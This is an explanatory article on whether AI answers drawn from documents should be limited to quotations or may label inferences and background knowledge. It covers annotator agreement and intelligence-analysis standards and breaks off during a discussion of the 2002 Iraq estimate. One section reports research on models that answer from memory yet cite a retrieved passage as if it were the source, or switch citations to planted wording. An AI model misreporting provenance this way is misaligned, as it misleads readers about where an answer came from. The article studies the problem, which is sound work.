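# Labeling or forbidding inferences when AI answers from sources

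## Two policies: forbid what cannot be quoted, or label it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Many products use one to answer questions from documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, a company's contracts, or the pages a search engine has just returned. Whoever builds such a product has to decide how far its answers may go beyond those documents. One policy limits the answer to what the documents state. Another lets the model add conclusions and background knowledge if it marks each addition.

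### How a model answers from documents

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages, searches for the few that best match the question, and adds them to the model's input next to the question, each with an identifier. The model writes its answer and, if its instructions ask for citations, puts the identifier of a passage after a sentence or paragraph. Ordinary code then turns the identifiers into links. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide for developers recommends citing passages in most systems, because whole documents are less useful to the reader and single lines are harder for the model to cite correctly.

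Such an answer draws on both the supplied text and what the model learned in training, which research papers call parametric knowledge. Nothing in the procedure keeps the two apart. The model generates a citation marker just as it generates the words before it, and no log records where the sentence came from. Readers naturally assume that the marker is based on such a record. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that readers who follow the link will find where the sentence came from.

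That promise is harder to keep when no passage contains the answer, as is often the case. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out. An encyclopedia paragraph gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), but not his age, 25. The running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, 558 minutes, is the sum of three figures (178, 179 and 201). Whoever adds them up must also know which films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

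*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of asking "Is Acme doing well?" about a fictional company's quarterly report. Arithmetic does not help here, because a model has to choose some evidence, such as revenue growth, and then apply a standard of doing well that the report does not contain.

### Three rules for what an answer may contain

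Under a quote-only policy, the system may assert only what a quotable passage states. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version, a search tool for more than 100,000 research papers on computational linguistics. A small model marks the parts of each retrieved passage that are relevant to the query, and the tool returns only those parts, word for word. A milder version, which Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* guide suggests to developers, lets the model draft its own sentences, then has it look for a direct quote supporting each claim and delete any claim for which it finds none.

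A middle rule allows whatever the sources entail, even if no passage states it. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, distinguish paraphrase from entailment symbolically. Let Q be the cited quotations and u a sentence of the answer. A paraphrase satisfies Q ⇔ u, meaning that it conveys the same information as the quotations. An entailed sentence need only satisfy Q ⇒ u, so it may leave out details or shorten a chain of reasoning, but it may not add a claim.

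Strict logical entailment is hard to apply to ordinary prose, so Rashkin's team proposed a looser test. A sentence s is attributable to a passage P if a typical listener would agree with "According to P, s". The sentence stating Harrison's age passes this test, even though the listener has to subtract to check it.

The labeling policy permits more than either rule. The system may go beyond its sources if it marks each statement that does so. Four provenance labels cover the possibilities:

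- *Quoted*: the exact words of a source.
- *Paraphrased*: a rewording that says the same as the source.
- *Inferred*: a statement that no source makes but that the model draws from what the sources say, often with an added assumption.
- *Own knowledge*: something the model learned in training.

Researchers have begun to build systems that label inferences. *GenProve* (2026) has models link every sentence of an answer to sentences in the sources and tag each link as quotation, compression or inference. *VisProve* (2026) uses the same three tags for questions about scientific documents, though it counts light rewording as quotation. Neither scheme has a tag for the model's own knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests a looser form of labeling, in which a model drafting with little citable support uses placeholders or "clearly labeled assumptions" instead of specifics it cannot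 back up.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks whether Mara Lind took part in a clinical trial, and the search step returns two passages. Source 1 reads, "The trial enrolled only adults." Source 2 reads, "Mara Lind, 15, was treated at the clinic." A model with no restrictions might write the four sentences in this table.

| Sentence in the answer | Label | Quote-only policy | Entailment rule | Labeling policy |
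|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled only adults." | Quoted (Source 1) | Stays | Stays | Stays, with its label |
| The clinic treated Mara Lind, aged 15. | Paraphrased (Source 2) | Stays, or goes back to the source's wording | Stays | Stays, with its label |
| Lind was not in the trial. | Inferred (Sources 1 and 2) | Goes | Depends on how strictly one reads "entail" | Stays, with its label |
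| Trials often exclude minors because of consent rules. | Own knowledge | Goes | Goes | Stays, with its label |

The quote-only policy leaves the user with two facts and no answer. The outcome under the entailment rule is less clear, because the two sources do not quite guarantee that Lind was not in the trial. She might have been 15 when the clinic treated her and 20 when the trial opened. The conclusion assumes that she was still a minor at enrollment and, more trivially, that a 15-year-old is not an adult. A logician would reject the conclusion, but a typical listener applying the "According to" test might well accept it, since people supply such assumptions without noticing. People disagree about exactly where the borders between the labels lie.

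The labeling policy keeps all four sentences and lets the user see that the model inferred the one that answers the question. A fuller label would also state the assumption: "Inferred from Sources 1 and 2, assuming that Lind was 15 when the trial enrolled its participants."

### Support and dependence

A label can mean two things, and a reader may not know which. It may indicate support, a relation between texts in which the source gives good reason to accept the statement, whatever produced it. Or it may indicate dependence, a causal relation in which the model would not have given the answer without the source. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that backs an output, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that helped produce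 it. They had mainly training data in mind for the second kind.

A document can support an answer that does not depend on it if the model already learned the fact in training. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and receives a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document, but it could have given the same answer without it. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and then attaches a source that agrees. The user would see the same answer and citation if the model had taken the answer from the document, so reading the source more carefully will not reveal which happened.

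The same thing could happen in the Lind example. If the trial were famous, the model might have known before it received Source 1 that the trial enrolled only adults. The label "quoted" would still be correct if it meant that the source supports the sentence, but wrong if the user took it to mean that the model depended on the source. "Own knowledge" describes a sentence's origin, so it could be correct even when the documents also support the sentence. Designers therefore have to decide whether each label stands for support or dependence.

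Experiments suggest that the gap matters in practice. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original fact must be recalling it from memory. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the method could classify, across six open models. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those claims. The rates are rough, since on one model the share rose from 8.5% to 17.6% as the false dates moved further from the true ones. All six models are also small by current standards.

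Abbas and colleagues also found that a standard program for checking support did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory. They attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. But the result also partly reflects a flaw in the program, which did not detect that the edited passages contradicted those claims. In ordinary use, though, where the passage is accurate, even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

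A model can also cite a source merely because its wording matches the answer. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planting words this way diverted the citation for 9% to 15% of the claims.

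Support is often enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but dependence matters to someone who is counting independent opinions. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, describe a user who suggests an answer to the model and finds that it agrees. The agreement is a second opinion if the model would have given that answer anyway, but it adds no evidence if the model gave the answer only because the user did. The basic way to find out is a removal test, in which researchers take away the information, here the user's suggestion, and run the model again.

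### Trust calibration and reliance

Even accurate labels would be of little use if readers drew the wrong lessons from them. Trust calibration is how closely a reader's trust in statements follows whether they are correct. The idea comes from research on automation, which, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), tried to help operators of industrial systems decide when to rely on their tools. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration as a match between trust and what the system can do, rather than a high or low overall level of trust, so more trust is not automatically better. If the label "inferred" makes readers doubt the sentence about Lind, their calibration improves only if inferred sentences are less reliable than quoted ones.

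Reliance is what readers do with an answer, such as adopting it unedited, rather than how much they say they trust it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Trust and reliance can differ, as when someone distrusts a system but has to use it. Experiments do not always separate the two. Researchers have used the same count, how often users follow the AI's predictions, to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

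### The case for each policy

Under the quote-only policy, nobody has to trust the model about what a source contains, because a program can compare each quotation with the source character by character. A program cannot check the label "inferred" this way, and the model may get the label wrong just as it may get the sentence wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, make the argument for medicine, where a clinician short of time cannot search a long guideline for the line that supports a claim but can read a short quote beside it. Recski and colleagues go further and argue that any system in which a model writes the final answer is prone to producing falsehoods. Their system can also decline to answer. Of 100 test passages, 53 were irrelevant to the query, and the model they trained returned nothing for 60.

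A verbatim quote guarantees exact wording, but a model can still quote the wrong thing. Only about 65% of the words this model selected were ones that human annotators had marked as relevant, and it missed more than half of the words they had marked.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they put 222 questions about clinical guidelines to 14 models. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. A strict version of the policy, which deleted every claim that the model's first choice of quotes didn't fully support, would therefore have removed most of Claude Opus 5's claims, even though the guidelines supported about three quarters of those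 removed.

The case for labeling is that users often ask for a conclusion, and forbidding the system to draw it does not stop readers from drawing it themselves. Most people who see the two quotations about Lind side by side will conclude that she was not in the trial, without noticing that this depends on her age at enrollment. A labeled inference shows them that step so they can question it.

Sarkar's team add that calling an answer "supported" hides differences that matter to readers. "The cat sat on the mat" supports answering "yes" to whether an animal sat there, given the harmless assumption that cats are animals. But when they asked four commercial systems for Acme's revenue, one answer treated "revenue" as the report's "total revenue" without saying so, and the user may have meant something else. Labels could help readers spend their limited checking time on the sentences that need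 it, though Sarkar and colleagues did not test their proposed labels on readers.

Whether the extra freedom of labeling is justified depends on three empirical questions. Can the labels be defined precisely enough for careful people to apply them the same way? Do models label truthfully, both about what a claim depends on and about what supports it? Do the labels help readers judge what to believe and what to check? A quote-only policy largely avoids the second question if it requires exact words. If it allows paraphrase, it also faces the first, because someone has to decide whether the paraphrase means the same as the passage.

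## Conceptual analysis: where paraphrase ends and inference begins

A provenance label works only if two careful people, given the same sentence and source, would usually choose the same label. "Quoted" comes close to meeting this standard, because software can search the source for the exact words. There is no similarly mechanical test for telling a paraphrase from an inference. Some researchers use logic to distinguish them and others rely on what an ordinary reader would accept, and the two methods often give different results.

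### Definitions from logic

Worledge and colleagues define kinds of answer by what implies what. Paraphrase (Q ⇔ u) and entailment (Q ⇒ u), with Q the cited quotations and u the sentence, sit between a stricter kind of answer and a freer one:

- *Quoted*: Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quotation word for word. The writer may add a few connecting words but may not misrepresent the original context.
- *Abstractive*: Q implies only those claims in u that carry a citation. The writer may add other claims freely.

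Everyday paraphrase is looser than Q ⇔ u. Someone who rewords a paragraph but leaves out a date would still usually be said to have paraphrased it. Under these definitions, the original only entails the reworded version, because a reader couldn't recover the date from the rewording.

The label "inferred" has no exact counterpart here. A conclusion is entailed if it follows from the quotations alone and abstractive if it needs an extra assumption. Anything the model adds from its own knowledge is also abstractive. These definitions therefore show whether a sentence adds something to the sources, but they do not distinguish a small step beyond the sources from an unrelated claim.

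Even the examples from Worledge's team do not quite fit the definitions. The team had GPT-4 answer whether the directors of two films came from the same country. According to one quotation, Enrique Dawi "was an Argentine film director and screenplay writer". In the paraphrased answer, Dawi "was recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema". The quotation does not mention recognition, so the sentence adds a claim and fails Q ⇔ u. The entailed answer calls Dawi Argentine, but in the only quotation about him that it cites, "Argentine" describes the film. A reader checking the citation has to infer his nationality from the film's. Most readers would accept both statements, which is why definitions that rely on readers give different results.

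### Definitions from a typical reader

Strict logical entailment assumes that the meanings of words are fixed in advance, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) point out in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Researchers in natural language inference, who build programs to decide whether one text follows from another, have rarely used so strict a standard. Most follow a definition that Dagan and colleagues proposed in 2006, under which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is "most likely true". This definition is looser than logical entailment because it accepts probable conclusions and lets the reader draw on common background knowledge that the text does not contain.

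The "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues falls somewhere between the two. It doesn't specify how confident the listener must be. It applies to the meaning of s in context, so "He was 25 years old" first becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".

In practice, Rashkin's team made the test stricter. They told annotators, who label examples by hand, to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. A sentence fails if it leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. But no reader can follow that instruction completely. Even the Harrison example requires assuming that "his" in "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison, and the team list it among their difficult cases for that reason. They also accept that an annotator's culture and expertise will affect such judgments.

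Researchers have disagreed about how to define textual entailment since the task began. In 2005, Zaenen and colleagues called for a more precise definition that would limit the use of world knowledge and separate the different kinds of inference. Manning replied in 2006 that annotators should judge naturally, because programs should model the inferences people really make. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski write that the field never reached a formal consensus, but that later datasets mostly followed Manning's approach.

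That approach makes sense for a program that has to understand people, but it suits provenance labels less well. Marking a sentence "inferred" is meant to show readers a step they might take without noticing, and people relying on natural judgment are most lenient about those steps.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the strict definitions and the "According to" test to six cases. The verdicts are themselves open to argument.

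| Source | Sentence in the answer | Definitions of Worledge and colleagues | "According to" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue reached $847.2 million | Total revenue was over $847 million | Entailed | Passes |
| Total revenue reached $847.2 million | Revenue was $847.2 million | Paraphrased if the two terms mean the same, otherwise abstractive | Probably passes |
| You will get this blood test "at least twice a year, or as often as he recommends" | Get this test at least twice a year | Abstractive | Should fail |
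| Asked if she would like to go to a party, Sophie answers, "I am too tired" | Sophie would prefer not to go | Abstractive | Passes with most listeners |
| The cat sat on the mat | An animal sat on the mat | Entailed if "cat" includes "animal" in its meaning | Passes |
| Acme's revenue grew | Acme is doing well | Abstractive | Fails, unless the report itself makes that judgment |

The rounded figure "over $847 million" loses information, since it would also describe revenue of $847.9 million. It is therefore not a paraphrase, although most people would call it one. "$847 million" without the "over" is harder to classify. It contradicts the source if taken literally, but readers know that companies round their figures. Annotators told to reject slight changes of detail could reasonably disagree about it.

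Whether "revenue" can replace "total revenue" depends on whether the user wants the figure for the whole company or, for example, for one division. The ambiguity is in the user's question, so comparing the sentence with the source will not show which figure the user wants.

Dropping a qualifier can make a statement weaker or stronger. "The trial enrolled adults" is weaker than "The trial enrolled only adults" and follows from it. In the blood test example, the shortened version is stronger than the source. The "he" in the source is the patient's doctor, and a patient whose doctor recommends one test a year satisfies the source but not the shortened version. Worledge and colleagues present the answer containing that version as entailed, so the dropped words are easy to miss.

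Sophie's reply carries an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. It is logically possible that she is tired and would still love to go, but almost nobody would read her reply that way. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, count such conclusions as entailed and divide entailment into two kinds. *Explicit* entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar, including synonyms and paraphrase. *Implied* entailment needs a further step, such as logical reasoning or drawing on world knowledge or the conventions of conversation. This division is close to the one between "paraphrased" and "inferred".

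The implied class covers a wide range, though. In another example, a colleague asks Alicia whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia answers that she "could do with a stiff drink". The dataset treats this answer as entailing that Alicia hopes to spend time with the colleague, but she might equally want to drink alone.

The border between paraphrase and inference also matters for software that automatically checks whether a source supports a claim. Havaldar's team trained a model on each of four older inference datasets and then tested it on their own examples. The models recognized 91% to 98% of the explicit entailments but only 50% to 71% of the implied ones. A checker trained this way could accept a paraphrase but reject an implied conclusion that readers would draw.

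A logician may treat this as a plain deduction, because a cat is an animal by definition. Someone who regards "cats are animals" as a fact about the world will say that the conclusion needs an extra premise. We can't tell from the two sentences who is right, and it hardly matters to a reader.

People can agree on every figure in Acme's report and still disagree about whether the company is doing well. A useful label would name the standard applied: "Inferred from the quarterly report, counting revenue growth as doing well."

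### Hidden premises

The conclusion that Mara Lind was not in the clinical trial seems to follow from two sentences. Written out in full, the argument has five premises, and the sources supply only two of them:

1. The trial enrolled only adults (Source 1).
2. Lind was 15 when the clinic treated her (Source 2).
3. She was still 15 when the trial enrolled its participants (assumed).
4. A 15-year-old is not an adult (assumed).
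5. Nobody took part in the trial without enrolling (assumed).

The conclusion follows strictly from the five premises together. Premise 3 is the obvious weak point, since the sources give no dates. Premise 4 can also fail, despite looking trivial, because a clinical trial's protocol defines "adult" for that trial. If the protocol counted everyone aged 15 or over as an adult, both sources would still be true and the conclusion could be false.

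Premise 4 also makes the label uncertain. An annotator who thinks "not 15" is part of the meaning of "adult" will not count it as an assumption, but one who thinks the age limit is a legal or medical fact will. The two can agree about Lind, the trial and the law and still label the inference differently.

Sarkar and colleagues, in a workshop paper of April 2026, propose a set of labels that depends on this distinction. They want to replace the single verdict "supported" with a *support relation* between a statement S and a document D, and they suggest five candidates. Their sentence about the cat illustrates most of them:

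- *Direct quotation*: "The cat sat on the mat."
- *Paraphrase*: "It sat on the mat."
- *Deduction*: the cat is able to sit.
- *Deduction with an added assumption*: an animal sat on the mat, given that cats are animals.
- *Induction*: the evidence makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, as when several quarters of growth suggest another.

They draw on Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the evidence for it and from the *warrant*, the principle that connects the two. In the Lind example, premise 4 is part of the warrant. Sarkar's team have not yet tested the labels on annotators. They plan to collect candidate relations from linguistics and philosophy, merge those that annotators confuse, then measure how well annotators agree on real pairs of statements and sources.

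They also see a serious problem with the plan, because almost any inference can be said to need a tacit premise. Their own example of a plain deduction, that the cat is able to sit, needs the premise that an animal is able to do whatever it does. That premise is as much an assumption as "cats are animals". If every such premise counts, no inference qualifies as a plain deduction.

Paraphrase has the same problem. Source 2 reads "Mara Lind, 15, was treated at the clinic", and the answer rewords this as the clinic treating Lind, "aged 15". The rewording relies on the convention that a bare number after a person's name is an age. No sensible annotator would call that an inference, because the premise is safe, but logic alone does not distinguish safe premises from risky ones.

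One practical option is for a label to state a premise only if the premise could plausibly be false in the given case and the conclusion would then fail. The label on the Lind sentence would mention her age at enrollment but not the rule that participants must enroll. It would mention the definition of "adult" only if there were reason to think the trial used an unusual one. This keeps labels short, but it replaces a question of logic with a judgment about plausibility, and people will disagree about that too.

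### Two sets of labels in use

Researchers who build datasets have to define where paraphrase ends and inference begins, because annotators need instructions. In *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), annotators traced each sentence of a text to the source sentences behind it and named the relation. The texts were mostly summaries and answers to questions, in English and Chinese. *GenProve*, whose models label their own answers, adopted three of TROVE's four relations.

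Zhu and colleagues define quotation in their main text as a full or partial copy of a source sentence, but their instructions to annotators also count paraphrase and reordering as quotation if only one source sentence is involved. *GenProve* has a similar mismatch. Its formal definition covers sentences that copy "or closely paraphrase" the source, but the experts who checked the labels allowed only minor grammatical changes, such as a different tense or word order.

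Both projects use *compression* for summaries, especially of several source sentences, and both also mention paraphrase in the definition. Annotators can therefore classify a reworded sentence as quotation or compression, depending on how many source sentences it draws on and which part of the instructions they remember.

Inference, for Zhu's team, includes conclusions that the source implies without stating, but also generalizations and sentences that add new details. The experts for GenProve accepted reasoning across several documents and "reasonable commonsense inference", but a separate rule required the cited sentences to fully support the statement without outside facts. The two rules conflict in a case like Lind's, where common sense supplies the outside fact.

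*Other.* Zhu's team kept a fourth relation for negation and contradiction. GenProve dropped it because it was rare and had no clear boundary.

Neither set has a label that means only "reworded, with nothing added or removed". This limits what we can learn from either project about a policy that permits paraphrase but forbids inference. A high score for recognizing "quotation" may come partly from paraphrases, and a "compression" may leave out a qualifier that matters. Showing these labels to readers creates a more immediate problem, because most people take "quotation" to mean the exact words.

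### How far annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

People agree fairly well on the simple question of whether a source supports a whole answer. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators on pilot examples, requiring a written justification for every rating, and had five of them judge each answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Two of the researchers also judged 50 examples from each of two datasets, and their agreement with the annotators was lower, at 0.61 and 0.54. The researchers were stricter. In one case, the answer said that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, while the source's sentence about the fund gave only the surname.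 The annotators accepted the answer, but the researchers rejected it because the surname alone left some doubt that it was the same person.

Annotators agree less when they also have to name the type of support. In TROVE, kappa for the type of relation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 across four groups that differed by language and number of documents. In each group, it was lower than agreement on which source sentences were involved (0.60 to 0.74). These figures may be somewhat inflated because the annotators started from labels proposed by GPT-4o.

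The clearest evidence about inference comes from *X-PARADE* (2023), a dataset of paired Wikipedia paragraphs in different languages. Annotators with translation experience marked each part of one paragraph as the *same* as something in the other, *new*, or *inferable* from the other with reasoning or background knowledge. They agreed much less on whether a sentence contained anything inferable (alpha of 0.16 to 0.25) than on whether it contained anything new (0.53 to 0.66).

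One dispute was over an English statement that the brown hare "changes its behavior in spring". According to the Spanish paragraph, hares fight only in the mating season, and males hardly eat during "this period (spring)". To infer the English statement, a reader has to work out that the mating season is in spring and that fighting only then amounts to a change in behavior. Only some annotators made the connection.

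The researchers looked at 41 disputed parts from a sample of the Spanish and English paragraphs. They judged that 29 were inferable, 5 were the same as the source, 4 were new, and 3 depended on how much the reader knew about the subject. So annotators disagreed mostly because some had missed a valid inference, and less often because someone had claimed an invalid one. This is encouraging for a system that labels and explains its own inferences, because checking a chain of reasoning is probably easier for readers than finding it themselves.

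Havaldar and colleagues got a more favorable result. They trained a classifier to separate explicit from implied entailments and ran it on four existing inference datasets. Human annotators agreed with 92% of its labels, and kappa between the annotators was 0.77. But the task was easier because the annotators already knew that the statement followed from the text and did not have to search a paragraph for the relevant part. The distinction between explicit and implied may be fairly clear once people have agreed that a conclusion follows.

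### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree mostly out of carelessness, which a majority vote would fix. They showed each pair of sentences to 50 people, who moved a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

They then fitted two statistical models to the ratings for each pair. One assumed a single correct answer with random error around it, and the other allowed the ratings to form several clusters. For most pairs, allowing more clusters made no difference. Where it did, the second model nearly always predicted held-back ratings better than the first. The raters of those pairs had split into groups, and new raters would probably split the same way. Disagreement also persisted when the researchers varied how much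 context the raters saw. Because the researchers deliberately gave raters little guidance, the study does not show how much detailed guidelines would reduce the disagreement.

Later work suggests that guidelines would help with only part of the problem. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) identified ten sources of disagreement. Some are artifacts of the task or habits of particular annotators, and better instructions could reduce these. Others come from real uncertainty about what a sentence means. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) likewise treats disagreement as a property of the population of readers rather than noise in the data.

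*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that models trained on majority votes tend to do better on examples where people agree. An automatic labeler may therefore be least reliable on the borderline sentences for which readers most need a label.

One response is to admit the doubt. Jiang and de Marneffe found that a system that could give an example several labels at once captured more of the possible readings than one that used a special "Complicated" label. An answer could similarly mark a sentence as "paraphrased or inferred", though this would give the reader one more label to interpret.

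### True statements that no source contains

Annotators cannot confirm the label "own knowledge" from the sources alone. In the Lind example, the model added that trials often exclude minors because of consent rules. An annotator with both sources can see that neither contains this claim, but cannot tell from them whether it is true, or whether the model learned it in training or made it up.

Common schemes for evaluating answers do not separate these possibilities. According to Sarkar and colleagues, AttrScore divides statements into attributable, contradictory and "extrapolatory", which means unsupported. FActScore uses supported, not supported and irrelevant. Both schemes give correct background knowledge the same label as an invention when the sources address neither. X-PARADE's "new" label also covers both.

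Statements that go beyond the sources are often harmless. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to human-written text, and only 54% of the news summaries in one dataset passed. In a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics, 16% of the human replies passed. Much of the text that failed was presumably true, but the test was designed not to measure truth.

Annotators who compare texts can therefore label a statement "not in the sources" but not "own knowledge", because the second label is a claim about where the model got the statement, and testing that requires evidence about the model. An honest label for the sentence on consent rules would be "not in the sources", perhaps with the model's account of where the sentence came from.

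### How few labels are enough

Sarkar and colleagues ask for the smallest set of relations that is still meaningful to annotators and readers. They suggest keeping a distinction only if trained annotators can recognize it and it makes a practical difference. *X-PARADE* similarly dropped a fourth label for differences in connotation, such as "slender" versus "scrawny". The label applied to less than 1% of the text, and annotators disagreed about it substantially.

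By those criteria, deduction, deduction with an assumption, and induction should probably share a single label, "inferred", because people cannot reliably tell them apart. The reader mainly needs to know what has to be true for the conclusion to hold, and a few words can explain that better than a category can.

Four labels remain, and each calls for a different kind of check:

| Label | What the reader has to check |
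|---|---|
| Quoted | That the words are in the source and the context does not change their meaning |
| Paraphrased | That the passage and the sentence say the same thing |
| Inferred | That the reasoning holds, including the assumption stated in the label |
| Not in the sources | Something other than the supplied documents |

Merging "paraphrased" and "inferred" into one label would remove the boundary that causes the most trouble. But it would also hide the difference that the labels are mainly meant to show, between rewording Lind's age and concluding that she was not in the trial.

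Borderline sentences need a rule. When the X-PARADE annotators disagreed about a passage, the researchers generally labeled it "inferable" if any annotator had. They made an exception when only one annotator had chosen "inferable" and all the others had chosen "same", because such passages were usually close translations. Applying this rule to AI answers would mean labeling a doubtful paraphrase as an inference. Readers would sometimes check a sentence unnecessarily, but they would less often mistake the model's conclusion for the source's. The rule also needs a limit on which premises count. If every tacit premise made a sentence an inference, nearly every sentence would carry that label and readers would learn nothing from it.

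## Professional records: intelligence analysis

Courts usually limit ordinary witnesses to what they saw or heard, but intelligence analysts also have to draw inferences. A government planning an attack does not announce it, so analysts have to infer the plan from intercepted messages, satellite images and informants of uneven reliability. Intelligence agencies have therefore had a policy of labeling inferences for decades, and official inquiries have documented one of its worst failures.

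The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive is close to the opposite of a quote-only policy, because analysts should present every judgment useful to their readers and should not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong.

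### Information, assumptions and judgments

Analysts have to make clear which statements convey information from sources and which convey their own assumptions or judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgment is a conclusion that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions, so it roughly matches the label "inferred". Quotation and paraphrase both count as "information".

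The directive also addresses hidden premises. Analysts should state an assumption if their argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

Two further labels describe uncertainty. *Likelihood* is the chance that an event will happen, on a scale of seven terms from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). *Confidence* is how well supported a judgment is, which includes the quantity and quality of its sources. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule.

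A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), requires analysts to add an endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of their analysis depends on one. A reader who looks up the source should be able to see why it is relevant. The directive therefore asks analysts to cite sources that they relied on and that support their analysis. Material that gives only background goes in a separate, optional list.

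Analysts must also describe a source's quality when it matters to a judgment, such as whether an informant had direct access or a motive to lie. ODNI encourages a summary of all the sources, which should mention any special expertise the analysts used. This mention of expertise is the closest equivalent to the label "own knowledge".

The main text of both directives dates from January 2015. Later amendments to Directive 203 cover annual training and the ombuds who hears complaints about biased analysis. Neither FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, nor ODNI's archived list includes a replacement for either directive, although the ODNI page carries a notice that its policies were under review. The main addition is a December 2024 supplement on open sources, which covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools, according to Pangea Research.

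### A specimen paragraph

This invented paragraph about a fictional country follows the rules:

> Norland will likely close the strait to foreign ships in May. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because only one person has reported on the navy's orders. A port official with a good record, but no access to the cabinet, said on 3 May that crews had orders to load mines.¹ Satellite images from 5 May show two minelayers at the loading pier.² We assume the navy is not preparing for an exercise. If it is, a closure in May is unlikely.

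The first sentence is a judgment, and "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. A separate sentence gives the confidence level and the reason for it. The next two sentences report information, and numbered endnotes identify their sources. The description of the port official helps readers decide how far to trust the report. Finally, the analysts state the assumption their argument depends on and how the judgment would change without it.

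A quote-only policy would leave just the two sentences about the official and the images. Readers would probably still conclude that Norland was about to close the strait, but they might not consider an exercise as another explanation.

### The Iraq estimate

ODNI wrote these standards partly in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, these led Congress to pass a law in 2004 that requires regular evaluation of intelligence reports, including whether they express uncertainty properly. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

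The agencies had produced the estimate in about three weeks in September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorize war. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the parts the White House later declassified. The agencies wrote that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", and most believed it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear program after 1991.

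In 2004, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs with the reports it was based on. The committee found that most of the major judgments either overstated those reports or were not supported by them, though the judgments on ballistic missiles were reasonable. The reports showed that Iraq was able to make chemical and biological weapons, was trying to buy materials with civilian and military uses, and had not fully accounted for its old stocks. From this, analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq might still have such weapons, but not that it had them.

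The evidence for particular programs was also thin. The agencies judged that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended" to deliver biological agents, but none of the reports the committee received described such a plan. Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question directly. The presidential WMD Commission later concluded that he had made up his story (*Case Study* of Iraq, 2005).

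The estimate labeled many sentences by opening them with "we judge" or "we assess", and a list at the end gave confidence levels for selected judgments. But these labels failed in at least three ways.

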